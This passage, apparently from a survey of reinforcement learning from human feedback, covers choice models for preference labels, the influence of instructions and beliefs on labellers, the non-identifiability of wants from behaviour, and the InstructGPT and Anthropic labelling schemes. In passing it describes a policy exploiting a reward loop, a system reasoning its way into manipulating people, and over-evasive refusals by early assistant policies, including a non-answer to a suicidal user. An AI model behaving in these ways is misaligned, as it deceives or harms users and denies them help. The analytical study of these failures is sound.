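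In the five-step example, the true reward is −1 for any step, while the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. A policy trained to maximise the total advantage, as if it were reward, still walks to the goal, because only steps away lower its total. Knox and colleagues proved this in general. If the best action in every situation has a value of exactly 0, the highest obtainable total is 0 everywhere, and a policy gets it by always taking the best action. So mistaking the advantage for reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. It can even speed up training, since the policy learns whether a step was good without having to wait for the consequences.

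The trouble comes from errors in the learned values, particularly in the constant added to all of them. Suppose the network learns values that are 1.5 too high, so a step towards the goal is worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5. This doesn't change the predicted labels for clips of equal length. But stepping away and back now earns 1 point in total, so the policy can collect unlimited points by pacing back and forth without finishing. In this example, any constant below 1 would be harmless.

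Knox and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds with simulated labels. They compared using the learned values as a reward with taking the action that has the highest learned value. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action is highest. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, which method did better depended, as they had predicted, on whether the policy could gain reward by going round in a loop. A loop that gains reward is harmful when the task should end and helpful when it should continue, and a loop that loses reward has the opposite effects. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode moved the best action's value closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that partial return is safe to assume.

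The argument also gives another way to interpret chatbot training. Developers usually train the policy to maximise the score of its next answer, without counting later turns. This is odd if the score is a reward, because rewards are supposed to add up over a whole conversation. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for how an answer affects the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations. Which one is right depends on whether labellers think ahead, for example when they compare a clarifying question with an immediate guess, and the delivery-grid task doesn't show whether they do.

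### Changing the labellers to fit the formula

Developers could also keep the formula and try to get people to follow it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this on a similar delivery task, each with a control group.

In the first study, the researchers showed each clip with its partial return or regret, without telling people to use the number. Calculating either number requires the true reward, so this study only shows that people can be influenced. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice pairs with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

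| What changed | People per group | Labels closer to partial return? | Labels closer to regret? | Effect on learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown with the clips | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Better for both |
| Training on the same task | 10 | Yes | Yes | Worse for partial return, better for regret |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Yes | No clear change | Better for both |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | Change not significant | Better for both |

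The third row is a follow-up in which people learned the rule on the delivery grid and then labelled clips of a spaceship with different rewards. Those who had learned regret reported more trouble focusing, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that they were tired. The poor result for partial return in the second row probably comes from the missing constant again. In another follow-up, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge by outcomes, including luck. The question instead moved people significantly towards regret, so the effect of a question can be hard to predict.

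The evidence on wording is weak. The study had only nine people per group after the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 they recruited, mostly because of comprehension and attention checks. Their significance tests compared individual labels, many of which came from the same person, so the tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The training study doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the trained groups also answered a different question, such as which path had the highest "score so far".

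Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods do not alter a person's reward function, only how the person turns it into a label. This is a reasonable description for the delivery grid, because everyone had learned the same rewards. Getting people to compare partial returns reduces error there, in the sense that a method that assumes they do so will recover those rewards better.

But it reduces error by changing the question. In the five-step example, the right answer is "neither" if the question is about immediate outcomes and "the first" if it is about decisions. Someone who switches answers when the question changes has not become more accurate. The people in the training study seem to have noticed the difference. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the rule picked the better path, on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.3 for people who had learned regret and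 4.2 for those who had learned partial return. People in the second group often gave labels that didn't match their own opinion of which path was better.

I think this is fine if developers use the labels for the question that people answered. Labels about immediate outcomes make sense as input to a system that will add up rewards and plan ahead, but they are a poor guide to which answer a chatbot should give if developers just train it to maximise the score of its next answer. Outside an experiment, nobody has taught the labellers a reward function, so it is much harder to check that new instructions have changed only how people express their judgements. A question about "better decision-making" might lead them to value caution more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels for different questions, since it is useful to know both that winning a lottery beats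 losing it and that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### What labellers expect the trained system to do

Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, and so assumes that the system will behave as well as possible after the clip ends. Labellers may not believe this. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road far from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that steers badly might go over the edge, either while copying the clip or later on.

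Their choice model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy that the labeller imagines the system following after training:

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(c_{1,t}) - \sum_{t}\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(c_{2,t})\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how consistent the labels are, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The beliefs in this model are about what the system will do next, whereas the labellers in the CUDA example had to guess what had already happened.

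Dandekar and colleagues also propose an ideal belief. For a fixed set of clip pairs, an ideal belief leads labellers to give labels that produce the best policy training can reach under any labelling of those pairs. If training can produce a perfect policy and the labels are unlimited and free of error, labellers should assume perfect behaviour. Otherwise a more pessimistic belief may be better.

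They prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the labeller's estimate and the ideal estimate of the value of one action in one situation. The trained policy's expected return $J$ then satisfies

$$J_{\text{actual belief}} \;\geq\; J_{\text{ideal belief}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 1$, the loss is at most 10. The proof assumes one-step clips, noise-free labels, and a policy that stores a separate choice for every situation, so it doesn't directly cover neural networks. Dandekar and colleagues treat the ideal as a theoretical reference point and don't suggest calculating it.

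The experiment used a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent moved randomly some fraction of the time, and a simulated labeller assumed a value for that fraction, which could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random moves the labeller expects | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
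| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, although its lead at 30% was small. When the agent moved randomly 10% of the time, a labeller who wrongly expected perfect control did better than one who correctly expected 10%. So an accurate belief and an ideal belief, as the paper defines it, can differ.

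To test whether such beliefs affect real labellers, Dandekar and colleagues showed people videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, with one clip faster and the other more cautious. They collected data from 259 people. After attention checks and balancing, they analysed 46 people in each group, using only answers given with extremely high confidence.

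People who had seen the car crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. People who saw neither video didn't differ significantly from either group. The crash video may have changed people's opinion of the car, as the researchers propose, or it may only have made them think about danger in general. To check, the researchers asked people what skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the other. They didn't train a policy on these labels, so the study gives no evidence that correcting labellers' beliefs would improve the resulting policy.

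Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limitations, or periodically showing them what the current policy does during training. They don't consider this manipulation if the examples are representative. A developer who hid the failures could use the same kind of video to get labels that favour bolder choices.

Labels that suit one system may also be wrong for a later one. In the table, an agent with perfect control reached a return of 3.47 with labels from someone who expected random moves half the time, compared with 7.92 with labels meant for a perfect agent. Developers who reuse old preference labels to train a more capable system could have the same problem, because the labels don't record what people thought the system could do.

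## An agent of unknown rationality: why choices alone do not reveal wants

The partial return, regret and belief-based models make different assumptions about what labellers compare, but all three assume that people tend to choose the option they rate higher. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They concluded that even someone who knew everything a person would ever do couldn't work out what the person wanted, and that preferring simpler explanations wouldn't fix this. Their paper is about inferring rewards from behaviour in general, but the argument also covers preference labels, because picking one of two answers is a kind of behaviour.

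### Behaviour as the output of a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour $\pi$ is a table of what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

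If an observer already knows a person's policy $\pi$, watching the person for longer cannot show what they want, because every compatible pair of reward function and planning method predicts the same actions. Three such pairs are easy to construct for any behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
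| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they least want |
| Indifferent: produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |

The indifferent planner would behave the same way with any reward other than zero, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. More sensible accounts of a person have the same problem. Suppose $(p, R)$ is a good account of someone, and let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with the negative of that reward. Then $(-p, -R)$ predicts the same behaviour, because the two sign changes cancel.

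This ambiguity is more harmful than the free constant in Bradley-Terry scores, which leaves the ranking of answers to a prompt unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann bound the harm using a theorem from Everitt and colleagues. Let $V_R$ be the total reward that a system's policy earns under $R$. Its shortfall from the best policy is $\max V_R - V_R$ if the person wants $R$, and $V_R - \min V_R$ if the person wants $-R$. The two shortfalls add up to $\max V_R - \min V_R$, the worst possible shortfall under $R$. So any policy falls short by at least half that amount under at least one of the two rewards, and both rewards are compatible with everything the person does.

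### One label, opposite rewards

Suppose labellers compare a flattering answer $F$ with an accurate answer $A$, and 75% of the labels favour the flattering one. The plain Bradley-Terry model gives a score gap of 1.10. Now let $b$ be the pull that flattery has on the choice without making the answer any better by the labeller's own standards:

$$P(F \succ A) = \sigma\big(r(F) - r(A) + b\big)$$

The labels determine only the sum inside the brackets.

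| Labeller | $r(F) - r(A)$ | $b$ | Predicted share choosing $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants flattery and chooses well | 1.10 | 0 | 75% |
| Doesn't mind which, but flattery sways them | 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Wants accuracy, but flattery sways them | −1.10 | 2.20 | 75% |

Labelling more pairs of answers may not help. If an answer's value and its pull both increase in proportion to how flattering it is, the labels show the total weight on flattery but not how much comes from each. The standard loss sets $b$ to zero, so the reward model scores the flattering answer higher and training makes such answers more common, which is what the first labeller wants but the opposite of what the third wants.

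Asking labellers whether they want flattery would not settle the question, because their answers are also behaviour, and the table $\pi$ already includes what a person would answer to any question. Someone who says they want accuracy may only want to sound like a person who does.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar case from poker. Alice holds a full house and can lose only if Bob has four tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and is going by the odds, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Looking inside Alice's head might distinguish them if one part of her reasoning estimated the chance of winning and another compared it with a half. But an observer would first have to decide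 which signal in her brain stood for "chance of winning", which also requires interpretation.

In a blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano, first author on the 2017 clip experiments, imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He considered the problem of finding even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants wide open. The table is enough to imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, a system needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. A more accurate predictor just reproduces those mistakes more accurately. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". He thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running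 a company.

Preference labels relax this limit somewhat, because a policy can outperform its labellers at the task, as it did with the backflip. But the policy can't improve on their judgement without some account of when they judge badly, and in the flattery example their judgement is in doubt.

### Why simpler pairs are no better

The anti-rational and indifferent pairs look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By this measure the contrived pairs do very well. Take the simplest compatible pair there is. A short program can apply its planner to its reward to get $\pi$, and a few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of the three pairs in the first table. Each of them is therefore at most a constant longer than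 the simplest pair. The sign-flipped version of a sensible account also costs only a constant:

$$K(-p, -R) \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c$$

The proofs require a reasonable programming language, in which such basic operations are short, because someone could always design a language that represents the true pair by the single character "0" and makes the description of every other pair extremely long.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is noticeably more complex than the contrived ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about biases. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how large this effect is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that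 philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes and haven't found one.

This doesn't establish the conjecture. If people act by planning towards things they want, the true pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer. The same construction works in physics, where someone could replace the laws of nature with one law that lists everything that happens, but few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

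The result for the sign-flipped pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it is weaker than it may sound. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. The theorem allows such a difference if $c$ is that large, but gives no reason to expect it to favour the true reward over its opposite.

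A reviewer for NIPS (2018) raised a related complaint in the published reviews about the submitted version, which put no upper bound on its constant. The same reviewer thought Everitt and colleagues had essentially proved the first result already, and that the new contribution was the argument about simplicity. Another reviewer objected that the paper used no human data, and that existing methods perform well enough even though they aren't guaranteed to recover the true reward.

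Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the complexity of the planner allows the other two. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but not mixtures of them. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's informal version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every technique that machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models. He still takes it as a sign that those techniques would fail too.

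### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief about rewards or planners a normative assumption if it favours one compatible pair over another and can't be deduced from observation alone. The usual choice model makes one such assumption, that people choose the option they want more than half the time. Developers who use Bradley-Terry don't encounter the ambiguity because they fix the planner before collecting any labels.

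Another possible assumption is that expressed regret is accurate. Suppose a labeller checks the flattering answer, finds it wrong and says "I shouldn't have picked that". Under this assumption, the remark is evidence that the accurate answer had the higher reward. If they add that they knew it was a bad choice at the time, that is also evidence of a faulty planner. Without the assumption, the remark is just more behaviour to explain, and it could come from someone who enjoys flattery and is embarrassed about it.

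Armstrong developed the idea in a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, which includes a thought experiment about anchoring. In the first version, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more after the seller compliments them than after an insult. In the third, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The behaviour has the same form each time, but Armstrong calls the first a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. He thinks we judge this way because we consider random numbers irrelevant to what people care about, and public humiliation very relevant. The flattery example is close to the second version, so even a thoughtful observer might not know how to classify that label.

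The assumptions matter more when a system can change the person. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses X, after which the agent presses a different button. The outsider may have overridden the agent's wishes, freed it from a constraint or changed what it enjoys. We know the agent's entire program, but nothing in it favours one of these descriptions over the others.

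A system that is unsure which description is right may even have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose that leaving someone alone is worth 10 according to their present wants. The system could instead make them crave something easy to supply, which would be worth 5 by those wants but 1,000 if the craving counts as what they really want. If the system gives a 2% probability to the craving counting, the expected value of manipulation is $0.98 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 1000 = 24.9$. This is more than 10, so the system manipulates them. Armstrong and Mindermann make this argument in general form.

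### Whether people already share the missing assumption

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share normative assumptions, and are fairly hopeful that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

Armstrong expects that training a system on people's judgements about each other's mistakes would be of some use but would fail badly in unusual cases. He objects that this amounts to asking people again, this time about bias, and that their judgements about bias are themselves biased. People also disagree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of choices between gambles in which people disagreed about which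 choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared understanding is probably enough to tell that someone who boards the wrong train didn't want to go where it was going, but it is less help in judging whether a labeller's liking for compliments is a bias or something the labeller really wants.

Some researchers have tried to build the shared understanding into a model. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If a system already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer a mistake. De Font-Reaulx also argues that most wants serve other wants, so a system can infer many wants from a few. Someone who gets a flu vaccine probably wants to avoid flu, and people who value their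 health presumably don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if they have never met one. But the method assumes that people act sensibly given their beliefs, and the evidence about anchovies must come from something Ben did or said. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for a person who wants to smoke only because they believe it is harmless.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests using resource rationality, the idea that many apparent mistakes are a sensible use of limited time and effort. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A hurried labeller might accept a fluent, flattering answer because checking it would take too long. A system that modelled this time pressure would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a similar system in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference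 for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, which can infer goals from failed plans as well as successful ones.

Zhi-Xuan and Carroll's group think that resource rationality may avoid the ambiguity where simplicity doesn't. It excludes the anti-rational planner because it assumes that people are trying to get what they want, which is a normative assumption and a fairly attractive one. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and expected it to be extremely difficult to apply. Resource rationality also doesn't settle what labellers want if they would still choose the flattering answer after an hour's thought, unless we assume that an hour is enough to remove the influence of flattery.

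### When a known bias helps

If developers knew the planner, human biases might be less of an obstacle than they seem. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tested how well a program could infer their rewards. They simulated each bias by altering one part of the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a situation as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Changing the probabilities of outcomes produced an optimist or someone with an illusion of control, and changing the discounting produced a short-sighted person. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice produced the Boltzmann model, the equivalent of Bradley-Terry for actions.

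The first tests used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The program was given the person's exact bias. After 30 observed steps, it inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, provided the bias had the right strength. This held for every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses. A simple grid world gave similar results.

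A driving simulation shows why choices alone do not reveal wants. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap whether or not they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed. Guessing uniformly among the four possible rewards gives a log loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss after watching the driver |
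|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The program learned almost nothing from the best planner, because a rational person's behaviour can be the same under many different rewards.

A known bias can also make labellers' preferences easier to tell apart. Suppose one labeller prefers accuracy to flattery by 4 points and another by 6. With no bias, they pick the flattering answer 1.8% and 0.2% of the time, and developers would need a lot of labels to distinguish them. If a known bias adds 5 points to the flattering answer for both, they pick it 73% and 27% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough.

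Chan and colleagues found that when the program treated biased people's mistakes as merely random, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, it was enough for the program to assume the right type of bias and roughly the right strength. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

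None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the program received the planner as an input. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they had no independent way to find out a real person's reward. The results are a good reason to study biases, but we can't use them to discover whether a real labeller's taste for flattery is a bias.

### Whether preferences are the right target

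Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not use human preferences as the target. They argue that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons and values, such as honesty or kindness, that people use to construct the ranking. People may also have no ranking for some pairs of options. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom may find that neither is better and that they are not equally good either, which a single score cannot represent.

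They accept reward models for narrow uses such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another. For a general assistant, they propose normative standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. In the flattery example, developers would then ask what a good assistant should do. If the standard requires honesty, the assistant gives the accurate answer both to the labeller who wants flattery and to the one who is merely swayed by it, so developers no longer have to tell them apart.

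This is an advantage, but it doesn't remove the inference problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. The people negotiating a standard also have to express their views through statements and votes, which need interpreting like any other choice.

A defender of preferences could also say that a system should satisfy informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. This would correct for the labeller who chose the flattering answer because they believed it. It would also respect the wishes of someone who knows the facts and still wants comfort, even where a strict standard of honesty would overrule them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences a partial solution, but they worry about wants that change for reasons other than learning,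 for example in an addictive environment. Someone who has come to enjoy flattery after months of receiving it needn't be misinformed about anything, and serving their current wants may reward the system for having changed them.

The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also change what developers ask labellers. They criticise current methods for often treating judgements about whether an answer meets a particular standard as overall preferences.

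## Two sets of labelling instructions: whose judgement a label expresses

When labellers are asked whether an answer meets a standard, somebody has to decide what the standard means. Developers can define it in the instructions or leave the definition to each labeller. OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices in the labelling schemes they each published for a language model in early 2022.

### InstructGPT: a screening test and written priorities

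Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers to prompts, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective.

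The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs to train the reward model. Contractors could use a shared chat room to ask the researchers about edge cases.

OpenAI's researchers changed the order of priorities partway through the project. They told contractors labelling the reward model's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. When contractors evaluated the finished models, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

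Ouyang and colleagues had a practical reason for this. Training a model to refuse requests means deciding what it should refuse, which varies between applications, and the model might also start refusing innocent requests. They left those decisions to later work. They say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that the models usually follow the user's instructions even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

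For the final evaluation, the researchers told contractors to count bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity as harmful. An answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless could still win if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Earlier in the project, the researchers had asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because contractors had to guess how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class.

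A sensible instruction can have side effects. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the trained model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that the instruction was partly responsible for this answer.

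Screened contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group without a screening test and kept their labels out of training. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made people's answers more uniform. These figures compare different people, and don't show whether one person would give the same label twice. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. If every comparison divided people in the same proportion, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16, so about one label in six would record the minority's view, and the data would not show which labels those were.

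### Anthropic's assistant: labellers define the terms

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They explain that they wanted to test training methods, not prescribe what the words mean.

The researchers recruited most of their labellers in the United States through Mechanical Turk. They looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well. Writing was also easier to spot-check than labels. They banned a few people for very poor work, but didn't exclude anyone for disagreeing with the researchers or with other labellers.

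Each labeller chatted with a model, saw two replies at every turn and picked one to continue with. In the helpfulness task, they were meant to pick the more helpful and honest reply. Anthropic's researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and labellers often preferred replies with broken web links. The resulting reward model had a similar weakness. It strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to a reply admitting ignorance. The researchers had written both of these replies themselves, so the reward model may do better on model-written replies like those in its training data.

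The harmlessness task was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Labellers picked the *more harmful* reply, and the researchers trained the reward model to score the other one higher. The researchers did this so that labellers could explore how far a model would go. In early versions, labellers had to provoke harmful replies but pick the least harmful one, and some got confused and made mistakes.

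The arrangement produced data about what to avoid but very little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. After the first turn, the conversation continued from the worse reply, so later comparisons tended to come from conversations that had already gone wrong. A bare "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well. Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimising harmlessness while under-optimising helpfulness. They had hoped the model would act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

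They partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, but some evasiveness seems to have remained. They later sampled 17 replies to each of a set of sensitive questions and printed the middle-ranked one. When the user asked what to do if they didn't want to live anymore, the printed reply was that the model didn't understand the question.

Labellers in this scheme judged either helpfulness or harmlessness in each task, so they never had to rank one against the other. The researchers set the balance by choosing the proportions in which to mix the data. Their first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, while large models trained on a mixture did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first classify the request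 and then score the reply accordingly.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labellers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, so they would often have chosen differently. The lower figure doesn't show that Anthropic's labellers were less reliable than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's 73% measures agreement between labellers, and the two schemes used different tasks.

### One request under both schemes

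Bai and colleagues give planning a bank robbery as an example of a harmful goal that a red-teamer might ask a model to help with. Suppose the model offers two replies, a workable plan and a short refusal. A contractor following OpenAI's instructions for training data would probably rank the plan higher, because it does what the user asked. An Anthropic red-teamer would also pick the plan, but to mark it as the more harmful reply.

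Suppose 75% of labellers pick the plan in both schemes. The Bradley-Terry gap has the same size but the opposite sign. The last column ignores all other replies and shows how often the policy would give the plan if it started out giving each of the two replies half the time and developers used $\beta = 0.5$.

| Scheme | What the labeller picks | Score of plan minus score of refusal | Share of plans after training |
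|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labels | The plan, as more helpful | +1.10 | 90% |
| Anthropic, red-teaming labels | The plan, as more harmful | −1.10 | 10% |

Even if the labellers all agreed that the plan is useful to the robber and bad for everyone else, the two sets of instructions could still lead to opposite rewards. Contractors in OpenAI's final evaluation would also have marked the plan down, since by then they were penalising answers that promoted illegal activity.

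A third reply might decline, explain why, and ask whether the user is in financial trouble. A contractor ranking all three replies for OpenAI would have to place it somewhere, most likely below the plan and above the short refusal. A red-teamer comparing it with the short refusal would find little difference in harm. Anthropic discarded comparisons where the labeller expressed only the weakest preference, so this one might not enter the data. The data would then do little to train the reward model to score the better refusal higher.

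### Three roles for a labeller

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear what labellers' judgements are for, and distinguishes three possible roles.

Labellers may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. In that role, they should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

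Labellers may instead provide *evidence*, either about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community believes, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence merely because they disagree with it act irrationally.

Labellers may also have *authority*, which means that their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the labellers are. A jury's verdict counts partly for this reason. Coyne doesn't think a single labeller has this authority, but he thinks a randomly chosen, representative group could act as a "mini-legislature" if the developers agreed to be bound by it. Developers would still set up the process, but he argues that this needn't make the authority a sham, since governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone.

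| Role of labellers | Whom to select | How to check labels | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who answer as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels, or against other labellers | As noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Against other labellers | Usually as error, so a majority answer may do |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement with designers or other labellers | As part of the finding, so keep the percentages |
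| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement with designers or other labellers | By a fair procedure, which needs a moral argument |

How to treat the 25% of labellers who didn't pick the robbery plan depends on whose judgement the labels express. If labellers are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can look at the case and decide who was right. If labellers are reporting a community's views, the 25% are part of what is being estimated, and removing them would make the estimate worse. If labellers have authority, the 25% were outvoted, and the developers need to explain why a majority should be enough.

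Coyne also argues that some roles can't be combined. Labellers can't have independent authority if developers selected them for agreeing with the designers. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the labeller would be tracking two standards at once. He makes an exception for designers who themselves want labels to follow the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority can be combined, as they are in a jury.

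### How well the roles fit the two schemes

Coyne classifies InstructGPT's scheme as extension. He cites the screening for agreement and the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The change of priorities between training and evaluation also supports his classification, because contractors changed what they counted as better when the researchers told them to.

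But Ouyang and colleagues also say they were aligning the model to the labellers' preferences, and implicitly to what OpenAI's customers found valuable, since the customers wrote most of the prompts. They asked contractors to infer what the user wanted, which makes a label partly evidence about the user. So extension describes well who had the final say in this scheme, but it describes less completely what the labels contain.

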